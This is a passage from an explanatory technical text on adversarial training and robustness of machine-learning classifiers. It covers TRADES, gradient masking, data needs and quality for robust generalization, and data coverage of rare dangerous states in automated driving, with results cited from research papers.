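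The example shows that a conflict can exist, but not how often real tasks contain one. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) attributes the conflict in its models entirely to features that are useful but easy to alter, and finds that the conflict would disappear without them. When Tsipras and colleagues used small samples of handwritten digits, adversarial training improved ordinary accuracy because it kept the network from relying on accidental patterns. Adversarial training on the full dataset reduced ordinary accuracy.

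Retraining on the small power grid did not reduce accuracy. The four inputs fully determine the simulator's label, and every new point had the correct label, so the task did not require trading accuracy for robustness.

The accuracy lost on unaltered inputs also varies between models trained on the same data. Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, trained classifiers to predict from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes. PGD training raised a linear model's balanced accuracy under attack from 64.1% to 71.9% and lowered it on unaltered records from 76.5% to 74.0%. A small neural network gained more under attack, from 62.8% to 74.2%, and lost less on unaltered records, from 78.3% to 77.5%. These figures are averages over three training runs.

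### Setting the balance with TRADES

If a conflict exists, engineers need a way to choose how much accuracy to give up. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, start by splitting the robust error into two parts:

$$\text{robust error}=\text{natural error}+\text{boundary error}.$$

Natural error is the share of unaltered inputs that the network gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie within ε of its decision boundary, so that an allowed change can flip the answer. Their training method, TRADES, has one term for each part:

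$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[L(f(x),y)+\frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}L(f(x),f(x'))\Big].$$

The first term rewards correct answers on unaltered inputs. The second penalizes differences between the network's outputs at $x$ and $x'$, which pushes the decision boundary away from the data. The factor $1/\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. The search for $x'$ works like PGD but starts from $x$ plus a tiny random change, because at $x$ the two outputs are identical and the gradient of the second term is zero.

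Zhang and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with different values of $1/\lambda$ and attacked them with 20 steps of PGD.

| $1/\lambda$ | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 0.4 | 87.9% | 41.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

As robustness grows, each further point of it lowers ordinary accuracy by more. Raising the setting from 0.1 to 1 adds 18 points of accuracy under attack and lowers ordinary accuracy by 4 points, while raising it from 1 to 5 adds 6 points and lowers ordinary accuracy by 5. On handwritten digits the loss was negligible, and ordinary accuracy stayed above 99% at every setting.

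Some of the apparent trade-off came from the training method. With a larger network and $1/\lambda=1$, TRADES reached 88.6% accuracy on unaltered images and 49.1% under attack, compared with 87.3% and 47.0% for Mądry and colleagues' network under the same attack. At $1/\lambda=6$, TRADES reached 84.9% on unaltered images and 56.6% under attack, and a 1,000-step attack lowered its accuracy only to 56.4%.

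The second term uses no label, so TRADES can also learn from unlabelled data. However, it penalises every change of answer within the box, including correct ones. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with points on a line whose true class alternates every ε. A perfect classifier has no natural error there but a robust error of 100%, while a classifier that always gives the same answer has a 50% error rate on both measures. Every point in this example is within ε of the true boundary, so the conflict arises because ε is too large for the task. On a power grid, the same penalty would push the network towards giving the same answer on both sides of the real limit between safe and unsafe operation. The single factor $1/\lambda$ also gives false alarms and missed dangers the same weight, whereas a grid operator would accept many false alarms to avoid one missed danger.

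### Fixed batches and moving targets

Adversarial retraining with a fixed batch replaces the inner maximum with examples made against the old weights. The linear case shows what can go wrong. If the old weights were $w_0$, each example in the batch carries the change $-\varepsilon\,y\,\mathrm{sign}(w_0)$. For new weights $w$, its margin is

$$y(w\cdot x+b)-\varepsilon\,w\cdot\mathrm{sign}(w_0).$$

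In a linear model, a fixed batch of adversarial examples reduces the margin by the worst-case amount only if every weight has kept its sign since the batch was generated. Training can therefore lower the loss on the batch by reversing some signs, but a new attack still reduces the margin by the full $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$.

In the example with 1,000 weak features, the old attack leaves them with a mean of −0.1 in the direction of the true class, so they are as informative as before but with the opposite sign. A classifier retrained only on that batch can get 99.9% of it right by predicting the class opposite to the one their average indicates, but it then gets almost all unaltered inputs wrong. If the training set contains equal numbers of original and altered inputs, the opposite correlations cancel and a linear classifier uses the reliable feature instead. With more altered inputs than originals,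 it starts to use the weak features with the reversed sign again. Fresh examples avoid this problem because the attack changes direction as soon as the weights do.

*HDXplore* (2021) compares retraining on a fixed set of images with retraining on a set updated at every pass. It uses hyperdimensional classifiers, which represent inputs as very long vectors and are not neural networks, and searches for images on which several of them disagree. When retraining reused the same images, the number of such disagreements kept rising. When the set was updated at every pass, the number fell from 296 to 153 without added perturbations and to 104 with them.

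Echeberria-Barrio, Gil-Lerchundi and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Deep Learning defenses Against Adversarial Examples Through Visualizations*, retrained part of a network that detects breast cancer in tissue images. The retrained network resisted 90% of the existing adversarial examples, and its ordinary accuracy fell only from 85.1% to 84.3%. The researchers could still make new adversarial examples without much difficulty, though they give no success rate. They describe repeated retraining of this kind as a defence that never ends.

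Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2016) found in *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* that training on a larger batch of adversarial examples can do harm. They trained networks on about 129,000 Android apps, of which 5,560 were malicious. Each input was a list of 545,333 yes-or-no features, such as whether the app asks to use the camera. The attack added at most 20 entries to the file in which an app declares its components and permissions. It removed nothing, so the app kept working and its correct label was still "malicious".

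The researchers then trained the networks for one more pass on 20, 100 or 250 altered malicious apps, mixed with harmless ones, and attacked them again. They measured the share of previously detected malware that got past the network after alteration. For a network trained on batches with 30% malware, adding 100 samples reduced this share from 73% to 67%, but adding 250 raised it to as much as 79%. A network trained with 40% malware showed the same pattern. For the network trained with 50% malware, only adding 250 samples helped, reducing the share from 69% to 68%.

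Even the improvement is uncertain, because an earlier table in the same paper lists 63% before retraining for a network of the same size trained with the same share of malware. That would make 67% a deterioration. Grosse and colleagues did not establish why more samples made the results worse. The extra training pass contained no unaltered malware, so the network may have learned to treat the added entries as signs of malware and become easier to fool with different ones.

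The grid network improved after retraining on one fixed batch, but it had only four inputs, and the original points remained in its training set. An attacker who can choose among hundreds of thousands of features has far more directions left to try after retraining.

### Training that only hides the gradient

Fresh adversarial examples are not enough if the attack that generates them is weak. A network can reach a low loss against a one-step attack either because it has become robust or because its loss surface curves so sharply near the data that the gradient at $x$ no longer points towards inputs that fool the network. In the latter case, the attack produces harmless examples while harmful ones remain in the box. Researchers call this gradient masking.

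Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, found this effect in a network for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Two of them, Kurakin and Goodfellow, had earlier trained the network with Samy Bengio on one-step examples and found it robust to one-step attacks. Tramèr and colleagues first moved each image a small random distance, to get away from the curved region, and then took the gradient step, keeping the whole change within the same budget. The table gives the share of images misclassified.

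| Attack | Ordinary training | One-step adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| One gradient step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Random step, then one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |

The third row shows that much of the weakness remained after training, although the second row suggests that most of it was gone. Against the adversarially trained network, a random first step helped the attacker more than a step along the network's own gradient. Examples made on a different, undefended network caused an error of 36.3%, more than the one-step attack with full access to the weights. An attack with less information should not do better, so this is a warning sign of masking.

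Training on a slightly stronger attack did not solve the problem. Tramèr and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits with the random-step attack, and it reached over 90% accuracy against that attack but only 18.0% against 20 steps of PGD.

Masking can also develop partway through training. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) reports that one-step examples on CIFAR-10 at first produced almost as much loss as PGD examples, but the two losses were far apart by the end of training. When the model was trained on PGD examples instead, the gap stayed small throughout. A developer who watched only the training loss would see it improve in both cases.

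Other defences that depended on misleading gradients failed in the same way. Zhang and colleagues list five such defences for CIFAR-10 whose accuracy fell to between 0% and 15% under attacks that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner designed to get around those gradients.

One remedy is to train against PGD, but adversarial training is typically more than ten times slower than ordinary training, according to Zhang and colleagues. Tramèr and colleagues proposed ensemble adversarial training, which needs less computation and takes some of the examples from other networks with fixed weights. The network being trained cannot weaken these examples by distorting its own gradient. With this method, the highest error on ImageNet under attacks transferred from unseen networks fell from 40.8% to about 34%, while ordinary error rose by about 2 points. The method gave no real protection against multi-step attacks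 with full access to the weights.

### Other kinds of change

The min-max objective constrains the network only within the chosen set of changes. In the linear case, a change with a straight-line length of at most $r$ can reduce the margin by up to $r\|w\|_2$, where $\|w\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of squared weights. This penalty can favour a different classifier from the one favoured by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$.

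If the attacker can instead make any change of Euclidean length 1.1, the classifier from the earlier example that uses the reliable feature is always wrong, although it was the more accurate of the two under the limit of 0.2 per feature. The attacker can put the entire change into that feature and reverse its sign. The classifier that averages 1,000 weak features has an $\|w\|_2$ of only 0.032, so the attack reduces its mean margin from 0.1 to 0.065, and it is still right about 98% of the time. A shift of 0.2 in every feature has a length of 6.3, so the classifier that uses the reliable feature withstands a long change spread over all features but fails under a much shorter one concentrated on a single feature.

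Tramèr and colleagues point out that a simple defence for images of digits, which needs no adversarial training, is to turn every pixel fully black or fully white before classifying. If a pixel was originally black or white, this erases any change smaller than half the range between the two. It doesn't help when an attacker changes a few pixels completely, or rotates the digit so that its strokes cover pixels that were blank before.

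Mądry and colleagues reported that their digit network, trained on changes limited per pixel, also kept good accuracy under changes with a considerable Euclidean length. They tested this only with PGD, a gradient-based attack. Thresholding makes the output flat almost everywhere, so if the network had learned something similar, PGD could have failed even if the network wasn't robust. When they raised the per-pixel limit, accuracy dropped sharply soon after the limit passed the value used in training.

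Garaev, Rasheed and Khan (2024), in *Not So Robust after All*, compared networks of several architectures against attacks limited in either the Euclidean length of the change to the image or the change to each pixel. They found that protection transferred poorly to attacks not used in training, both after adversarial training and after ordinary training on a dataset built only from features that are hard to alter.

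A defence can work much better against some attacks than others, even when all of them obey the same limit. In a 2017 competition on ImageNet pictures, attacks could change each pixel only by a limited amount. Tramèr and colleagues report that the winning defence averaged 95.3% accuracy but fell to 11.8% against some attacks. The entry with the highest worst-case accuracy never fell below 53.6%.

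Changes of the same kind as those used in training, but larger, are sometimes less of a problem. In the 2026 census experiment, the training attack moved the inputs by at most 0.1 standard deviations, but the gains described above were measured under attacks of up to 0.3. Rivas and Frank altered only six numerical fields, such as age and weekly working hours, and kept the seven categorical fields fixed, so these gains do not extend to records with a changed category. PGD training also did not correct a different error, the linear model's tendency to predict a high income more often for men than for women. On unaltered records, this gap was 19.0 percentage points before training and 18.5 points after. Under attack, the gap widened by 4.9 points without the training and by 0.7 points with it.

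Changes caused by weather and physical objects usually fall outside a small box. A limit of 8 out of 255 allows each colour value to move by about 3% of its range. Fog can shift the colours across a whole picture by more than that, and a sticker on a road sign completely replaces the pixels under it. Training inside the box may help with such changes, but the training objective does not include them.

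Developers can put rotations or stickers into the inner maximum instead, if they can search over them and know that the correct answer stays the same. Tsipras and colleagues therefore treat the choice of permitted changes as specific to each application. For a car's camera, the set of changes would have to include every kind of fog, glare and damage that the car might meet, which no simple formula describes.

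## How much data robustness needs, and of what quality

Adversarial training requires a network to classify small perturbations of each training example correctly, but the network still learns from a limited number of examples. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, trained a CIFAR-10 network against PGD attacks until it classified nearly all of its training images correctly under attack. Much of this robustness did not carry over to new images. The network classified about 87% of unaltered test images correctly, but only 47% of attacked ones. The same procedure on handwritten digits gave about 90% accuracy under attack, with only a small gap between training and test images.

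### Two clouds of points

To find out how many more examples robustness takes, Schmidt and colleagues analysed a deliberately simple task. Two classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, are equally common, and an input of class $y$ is

$$x = y\,\theta^* + \sigma g,$$

where $\theta^*$ is a fixed vector with $d$ coordinates, $g$ is random noise with a standard deviation of 1 in each coordinate, and $\sigma$ sets the noise level. The inputs form two round clouds, centred on $\theta^*$ and $-\theta^*$. The length of $\theta^*$ is $\sqrt d$, so a typical coordinate has a size of about 1. The noise level is proportional to $d^{1/4}$, so when $d$ is large no single coordinate reveals much about the class.

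The learner doesn't know $\theta^*$ and has to estimate it from $n$ labelled examples. A natural estimate reverses the sign of the examples from class −1 and takes the average:

$$w=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n y_i x_i.$$

Each weight then equals the correct value plus an error of about $\sigma/\sqrt n$. The classifier answers with the sign of $w\cdot x$.

On a new input, the average margin is $w\cdot\theta^*$, or about $d$. Errors in the weights hardly change it because they help as often as they hurt and mostly cancel in the sum. The new input's own noise moves the margin by about $\sigma\|w\|_2$. With a single training example, this is roughly $\sigma^2\sqrt d$, a fixed fraction of $d$ because $\sigma^2$ is proportional to $\sqrt d$. If the noise is low enough to make that fraction small, one example is enough for an error rate of at most 1%.

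An attacker who can change every coordinate by ε reduces the margin by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, as for any linear classifier. This time the errors in the weights don't cancel, because the attacker moves each coordinate in whichever direction its weight makes harmful. With few examples the errors dominate the weights, so $\|w\|_1$ is about $d\sigma/\sqrt n$. The average margin stays positive if

$$d>\varepsilon\,\frac{d\sigma}{\sqrt n},\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad n>\varepsilon^2\sigma^2.$$

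Since $\sigma^2$ grows with $\sqrt d$, the number of examples must grow with $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$. One example is still enough when the budget $\varepsilon$ is below about $\tfrac14 d^{-1/4}$.

Suppose the data has 10,000 coordinates, each entry of $\theta^*$ is 1 or −1, and $\sigma=5$. With one training example, the classifier's average margin of 10,000 is almost four times the standard deviation of the noise, and it errs on fewer than one input in 10,000. But the absolute values of its weights add up to about 40,700, so an attacker with ε = 0.5 can reduce the margin by about 20,300 and make the classifier wrong on almost every input. With ten examples, the weights are more accurate and their absolute values add up to only about 15,100. The same attack then removes three quarters of the average margin, and the classifier is still right more than 99% of the time.

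With 100 coordinates and the noise in the same proportion to $d^{1/4}$, $\sigma$ is 1.58. One example then determines each weight as accurately as ten examples did with 10,000 coordinates. Raising $d$ from 100 to 10,000 multiplies $\sqrt d$ by ten, so ten times as many examples are needed.

Schmidt and colleagues prove that no learning algorithm can avoid this. If $\theta^*$ is random and $n$ is below a constant times $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$, every algorithm has an expected robust error of almost one half. Their proof starts from the best estimate of $\theta^*$ given the examples. With few examples, the coordinates of this estimate are only about $\sqrt n/\sigma$ in size, and the largest is greater by a factor of about $\sqrt{2\log d}$. If even the largest is below $\varepsilon$, the attacker can subtract the whole estimate from inputs of class +1 and add it to inputs of class −1. The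 two classes then look identical to anyone who has seen only those examples.

The attacker uses one fixed shift for each class, so the bound also applies without an attacker. A change in conditions that moves the class averages by up to ε per coordinate can do the same damage. In the two clouds, a classifier that is both accurate and robust exists, and the learner only lacks the data to find it. In the example with 1,000 weak features, even perfect knowledge of the data could not give such a classifier.

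### From clouds to photographs

An engineer cannot use the theorem to work out how many photographs to collect. The need for extra data comes from the noise level, and Schmidt and colleagues point out that real images may have much less noise relative to the differences between classes. The bound also applies to methods that have to work for most values of $\theta^*$, so a method with some prior knowledge of the right answer could need fewer examples. Finally, the model assumes that classes are round clouds with a flat boundary between them and that every coordinate has independent noise. Real classes do not have this shape, and neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated.

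A second model in the same paper shows how much prior knowledge can help. Each coordinate of an example is +1 or −1 and matches its class's pattern slightly more than half the time. Linear classifiers again need many more examples for robust accuracy than for ordinary accuracy, but a classifier that first rounds every coordinate to +1 or −1 needs only one example to achieve both. When Schmidt and colleagues built a similar rounding step into networks for handwritten digits, which are almost purely black and white, the networks became robust with far fewer training images. The step made no noticeable difference on CIFAR-10.

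They also trained networks on subsets of different sizes from three image collections and attacked them with 20 steps of PGD. Reaching a given accuracy under attack took many more images than reaching it on unaltered images. On the largest collection, over 600,000 photographs of house numbers, ordinary accuracy stopped improving well before robust accuracy did. These results agree with the direction of the theorem but don't confirm the $\sqrt d$, because the experiments varied the number of images and not the number of coordinates.

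### Robust overfitting

A shortage of data also changes how long training should last. *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training* (Dong, Liu and Shang, 2021) describes robust overfitting, a pattern that Rice and colleagues reported and named in 2020. As adversarial training proceeds, accuracy on attacked test images rises to a peak and then falls steadily until the end, even though the network keeps fitting the attacked training images better. Rice and colleagues saw this across datasets, architectures and types of attack. In ordinary training, by contrast, well-tuned image networks seldom overfit much, according to Schmidt and colleagues.

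The simplest response is early stopping. A developer sets some images aside, attacks them after each pass through the data, and keeps the weights from the pass with the best result. Dong and colleagues report that no other remedy had removed the problem completely. Early stopping keeps the best robustness reached during training but doesn't improve on it, so developers turned to more data.

The extra images don't need human labels. In the model with two clouds, a classifier built from a single labelled example labels new, unaltered points almost perfectly. Those labels can supply the larger training set that robustness requires. The method fails where the first classifier is systematically wrong, as the grid classifier might be in a corner with no training points, because its mistakes then become training labels.

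Carmon and colleagues (2019) used extra unlabelled images to train a CIFAR-10 classifier. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, lists its robust accuracy as 59.5% at a perturbation budget of 8/255. RobustBench uses AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that is usually somewhat stronger than PGD alone. TRADES without extra data had reached 56.6% under a 20-step PGD attack, so the gain was probably at least three points, although the two networks may differ in other ways.

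Gowal and colleagues (2021) trained a network with artificial images from a generator, a model that produces new pictures resembling those it learned from. Their network scored 66.1%, according to CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness*, a page of benchmark results. Wang and colleagues (2023) used better diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture in many small steps. Their network used 50 million generated images and scored 70.7%, according to a copy of the leaderboard in Nicholas Carlini's *Initial Query*. CodeSOTA lists the same architecture for both networks, so the 4.6-point gain did not come from a larger model, but training details may have contributed.

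### A scaling law with a term for quality

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tested the limits of this approach. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million images from seven versions of their generators, which differed in realism. They measured realism by FID, which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones. An FID of zero means the statistics match, and the seven versions ranged from 35.5 down to 1.65.

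They then fitted a formula for the loss on attacked test images. With $N$ weights, $D$ training images and an FID of $q$, it is

$$L=\frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}}+\frac{9.89\,(1+q)^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}}+0.48\,(1+q)^{0.16}.$$

Larger networks shrink the first term and more images shrink the second, but both shrink slowly. Halving the second term, for example, takes about 20 times as many images. The third term depends only on how realistic the images are, so more computing or more data from the same generator cannot reduce it.

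Bartoldson and colleagues also found that accuracy under attack is close to $1.26-0.75L$, where $L$ is the loss. With unlimited weights and images, the two formulas together give a ceiling of about 70% for a generator with an FID of 14, 84% for their best generator and 90% for a perfect one. The ceiling therefore depends on how realistic the images are. Its exact value is uncertain, because another formula they fitted gives a lowest possible loss of 0.52 instead of 0.48, which would lower the 90% ceiling to 87%.

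The formulas helped in choosing how to spend a fixed amount of computing. By these formulas, Wang and colleagues' network was too large for the number of images it was trained on. With the same amount of computing, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network less than a third of the size on more images and reached 71.6%.

Their best network had 366 million weights and trained on 500 million samples. They drew these from 300 million different generated images and added one real CIFAR-10 image for every seven generated ones. The network classified 93.7% of unaltered test images correctly and 73.7% under AutoAttack. Another network, trained on 300 million generated images and no real ones, reached 71.7% under attack.

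Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance by this route would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, even with a perfect generator. That is several hundred million times the computing their best network used, and it would take 25,000 of the fastest processors of the time 3,000 years. The estimate extrapolates far beyond the networks they trained, so it can only indicate the rough scale. It also assumes their training method, and a more efficient one would change the figure.

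### Scores in 2026

The record for robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has since risen from 73.7% to 75.3% without new data. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) achieved this by taking adversarially trained networks and adding an operation that suppresses small variations in their internal features around the average.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the 186 networks on RobustBench with ordinary ones. As of July 2026, the newest entry on the leaderboard was from 2024, and MeanSparse networks had the highest robust accuracy on all three datasets.

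| Dataset | Budget | Best robust accuracy | Same network, unaltered images | Best ordinary network, unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 44.8% | 75.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

The last two columns overstate how much ordinary accuracy is lost by making networks robust, because the best ordinary networks often have different architectures. Where Bunzel could compare robust and ordinary networks with the same architecture, the robust ones lost an average of 7.9 points of ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. CIFAR-100 has as many images as CIFAR-10 but ten times as many classes, so having fewer examples per class may explain part of its low scores.

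Sources differ slightly on the record. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks Bartoldson and colleagues' network first on CIFAR-10, which would make the record 73.7%. AutoAttack can miss failures that an attack tailored to a particular defence would find. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), AutoAttack succeeded at most 52% of the time against a CIFAR-100 defence, while a tailored attack succeeded more than 85% of the time.

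### Images that no longer fit their labels

Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that the 90% ceiling with perfect data and unlimited computing arose because some attacked images no longer matched their labels. Their best network had misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 attacked test images. Three team members assigned each misclassified image to one of the ten classes and noted their confidence. GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model from OpenAI, served as a fourth judge.

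On average, the three people chose the original label for about 64% of the images. Assuming they would recognise every image that the network got right, their accuracy on the full set would be 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling.

Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid if at least two of the four judges chose its original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. They found 727 invalid images. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong label, for instance because the attack had turned one animal into a recognisable picture of another. The rest were too unclear to recognise. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.5% and the estimate for people rises to 96.5%.

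This is direct evidence that a budget of 8/255 is too large for some CIFAR-10 images, as Tramèr and colleagues had shown for a larger budget on digits. The judges' score is less certain, because the judges were few and belonged to the team that proposed the explanation. They were also wrong on about a tenth of the same images before any attack, so some of the images were already hard to recognise. The attack was designed to fool the network, and one designed to fool people might have lowered the judges' score further.

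Invalid images also affect training. In an example from Bartoldson and colleagues, the weaker ten-step attack used in training changed a picture of a horse into something between a horse and a dog, but adversarial training still labels it "horse".

### What makes training data good

Researchers use "quality" to mean several properties, and a dataset can have some without the others. The most obvious is whether the labels are correct. A wrong label does more harm in adversarial training than in ordinary training, because the network is trained to give the wrong answer throughout the box around the point, and that box may overlap the boxes of correctly labelled neighbours. Dong and colleagues cite work by Sanyal and colleagues suggesting that label errors may be a source of adversarial vulnerability. They also cite a survey that found few such errors in the standard benchmarks. In engineering,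 errors can come from the simulator. More points would only reproduce the error wherever the simplified calculation behind the small grid study is wrong about the real grid.

A generated image can have the right label and still differ from anything a camera would record. FID measures realism across a whole set of images, so it can't identify which ones are unrealistic. It compares the generated set with an existing set of real images, so a low FID doesn't show that either set contains the rare situations that matter for safety, such as unusual driving scenes.

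Correct labels and perfect realism are still not enough, because real data contains features that predict the class well but are easy to alter. Researchers call these non-robust features, and the 1,000 weak features in Tsipras and colleagues' example are of this type. Dong and colleagues cite Ilyas and colleagues (2019) for the finding that only some of the features a network can learn help it withstand attacks. Removing bad examples doesn't solve this problem when every example contains non-robust features.

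### Removing the hard examples

Dong and colleagues studied yet another property, how typical or ambiguous an example is. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with adversarial training and recorded, after every pass through the data, whether the network classified each training image correctly under attack. An image's learning stability is the share of passes in which it did:

$$s(x)=\frac{1}{T}\,\big|\{t : f_t(x+\Delta)=y\}\big|,$$

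where $T$ is the number of passes, $f_t$ the network after pass $t$ and $\Delta$ the perturbation. An image that the network got right in 150 of 200 passes has a stability of 0.75. The values varied between training runs, but the ranking of the images was similar across different starting weights, training methods and architectures. The least stable images looked ambiguous, and under attack even people could not easily recognise them. Dong and colleagues call these images low-quality, though most of them were not simply mislabelled.

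Researchers split the CIFAR-10 training set into a stable and an unstable half, with equal numbers of images from each class. Adversarial training on the stable half gave high robustness with almost no robust overfitting, while the unstable half gave much poorer results. In ordinary training, however, the unstable half produced the more accurate network.

Next they removed more and more images, either at random or starting with the least stable, and trained a new network each time. Random removal quickly reduced robust accuracy under AutoAttack. When they removed the least stable images first and trained with PGD, they lost less than one point of robust accuracy after discarding up to 40% of CIFAR-10, 60% of CIFAR-100 or 50% of Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, removing only the very least stable images even improved robustness slightly.

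Removing unstable images from CIFAR-10, about 30% of the training set for PGD training or 50% for TRADES, eliminated robust overfitting, while removing the same number at random did not. Both training sets were the same size, so the choice of images must have made the difference. Removing unstable images also narrowed the gap between accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack and accuracy under AutoAttack, so the PGD test, which takes less compute, became less misleading.

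This is consistent with the evidence that robustness needs more data. The number of useful examples still matters, since removing images at random did reduce robustness. Dong and colleagues suspect that the unstable images lie close to the decision boundary, where the boxes around images of different classes may overlap. No network can assign both labels to a point in the overlap, and training it to do so may distort the boundary elsewhere. The invalid training image that Bartoldson and colleagues found three years later fits this explanation. Much of what looks like poor data may therefore result from a perturbation budget that is too large for certain images.

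Discarding unstable examples is risky in safety-critical systems. A network may have trouble learning an example because the example is ambiguous or because it is one of very few that show a rare and dangerous state. Learning stability does not distinguish between the two cases. Where a simulator or an expert can supply correct labels, as on the small power grid, an engineer can keep the difficult examples in the training set and relabel them or reduce the budget around them.

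## What it means for data to cover rare dangerous states

To judge whether a dataset has enough examples of dangerous states, an engineer must compare it with the states the system will meet. In automated driving, this comparison starts from the operational design domain, the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the developer intends the car to drive itself. A car that needs no human supervisor within its domain parks itself when those conditions no longer hold, according to *Leveraging LiDAR-Based Simulations to Quantify the Complexity of the Static Environment*. *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) defines coverage relative to this domain. The same recordings can therefore cover the domain of a shuttle that runs on dry days in one town but leave large gaps for a taxi that also drives in snow.

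### Conditions, combinations, boundaries and mistakes

Coverage of single conditions is the easiest to check, because a developer only has to count the records that show rain, darkness or a cyclist. A dataset can pass this check and still lack most combinations of conditions. Ten yes-or-no conditions give $2^{10}$ = 1,024 combinations. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 driving records and each condition appears in about 1,000 of them, independently of the others. The probability that a record shows a particular set of four conditions and none of the other six is $0.1^4 \times 0.9^6$, or about 1 in 19,000. That combination is therefore more likely to be missing from the dataset than present. Of the 1,024 combinations, 848 involve four or more conditions, and each of these is at least as unlikely to appear. Real conditions are not independent, which makes some dangerous combinations more common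 than this and others rarer.

*Comparative Evaluation of EfficientNet-B3, Vision Transformers, and RETFound* describes an extreme case from eye medicine. The dataset covered each of seven diagnoses and each of two image widths, but the widths did not vary independently of the diagnoses. Images of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, were 1,024 pixels wide, and those of the other six classes were 512 pixels wide. A rule that used only width to identify the disease was right for 11,221 of 11,223 images. A network could therefore learn to separate this disease from the rest without learning what it looks like.

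A dataset may also have too few points near the true boundary. On the 14-bus grid, so few of the evenly spaced points were safe that they gave little information about where the safe region ended. Concentrating new points near the boundary helps, but the boundary has only one dimension fewer than the input space, so with 29 inputs and ten values per input, covering it still requires about $10^{28}$ points instead of about $10^{29}$.

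The hardest states to find in ordinary recordings are those a system reaches only through its own mistakes. A careful human driver seldom drifts halfway onto the verge, so recordings of careful driving hardly ever show how to get back onto the road. A network that steers slightly worse than that driver may often end up on the verge, a state its training data rarely covers.

### How long a rare state stays out of the data

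Suppose a dangerous state has a chance of one in a million per mile. In a million miles of driving it occurs once on average, but the probability that it doesn't occur at all is

$$(1-10^{-6})^{10^6}\approx e^{-1}\approx 37\%.$$

A 95% chance of recording it at least once takes 3 million miles, and collecting 100 examples takes about 100 million.

The same calculation limits what a test can show. If a system fails with probability $p$ in each of $n$ independent trials, the chance of seeing no failure is about $e^{-pn}$, which drops to 5% when $pn$ is about 3. So after $n$ trials without a failure, the failure rate could be as high as about $3/n$ at 95% confidence.

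Human drivers cover about 100 million miles per fatal accident, according to *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022). An automated car would need to drive 300 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that its rate is no higher. *Navigating the Edge with the State-of-the-Art Insights into Corner Case Identification* (Shimanuki, Nascimento and colleagues, 2025) cites figures from the robotaxi company Waymo for more than 22 million miles up to June 2024. In those figures, Waymo's cars had 84% fewer crashes in which an airbag opened and 73% fewer that caused injuries than human drivers in similar surroundings. That distance is long enough to compare rates for these crashes but too short to compare death rates, because human drivers would have an 80% chance of covering 22 million miles without a fatal accident.

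The trials must also be independent. *Code-Free Automated Machine-Learning (AutoML) Classification of Curated MRI Images* reports that a classifier for rare neurological diseases made no errors on its internal test set, but advises caution about this result. Patient identifiers were missing, so neighbouring slices from one patient's scan may have been in both the training and the test data. Even when data are split by patient, 20 slices from one patient provide less evidence than one slice from each of 20 patients.

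A model can be 99.9% accurate and still fail every time in a state that makes up 0.1% of the data, so developers have to measure its accuracy in that state separately.

*WOD-E2E* (2025) describes a driving dataset built by discarding nearly all the recordings to isolate unusual situations. An automatic search selected 6,888 miles, or 0.1% of the data, and human reviewers kept about 30% of that, leaving roughly 2,000 miles out of about 7 million.

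Rare situations are not always dangerous. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) presents a dataset of 1,000 scenarios that includes accidents and road closures. The paper also counts night driving as rare, because 88% of the scenarios in a reference dataset take place by day. A developer using such a dataset still has to check how many of its scenarios test a safety-relevant decision.

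### The curse of rarity

Collecting more ordinary data will eventually capture some dangerous states, but training may learn little from them. Liu and Feng call this the curse of rarity. Each training step uses a batch of samples to estimate how to change the network's weights. If ordinary samples carry no information about danger, their effects on the relevant weights cancel out on average, but they still add noise to the estimate from any one batch.

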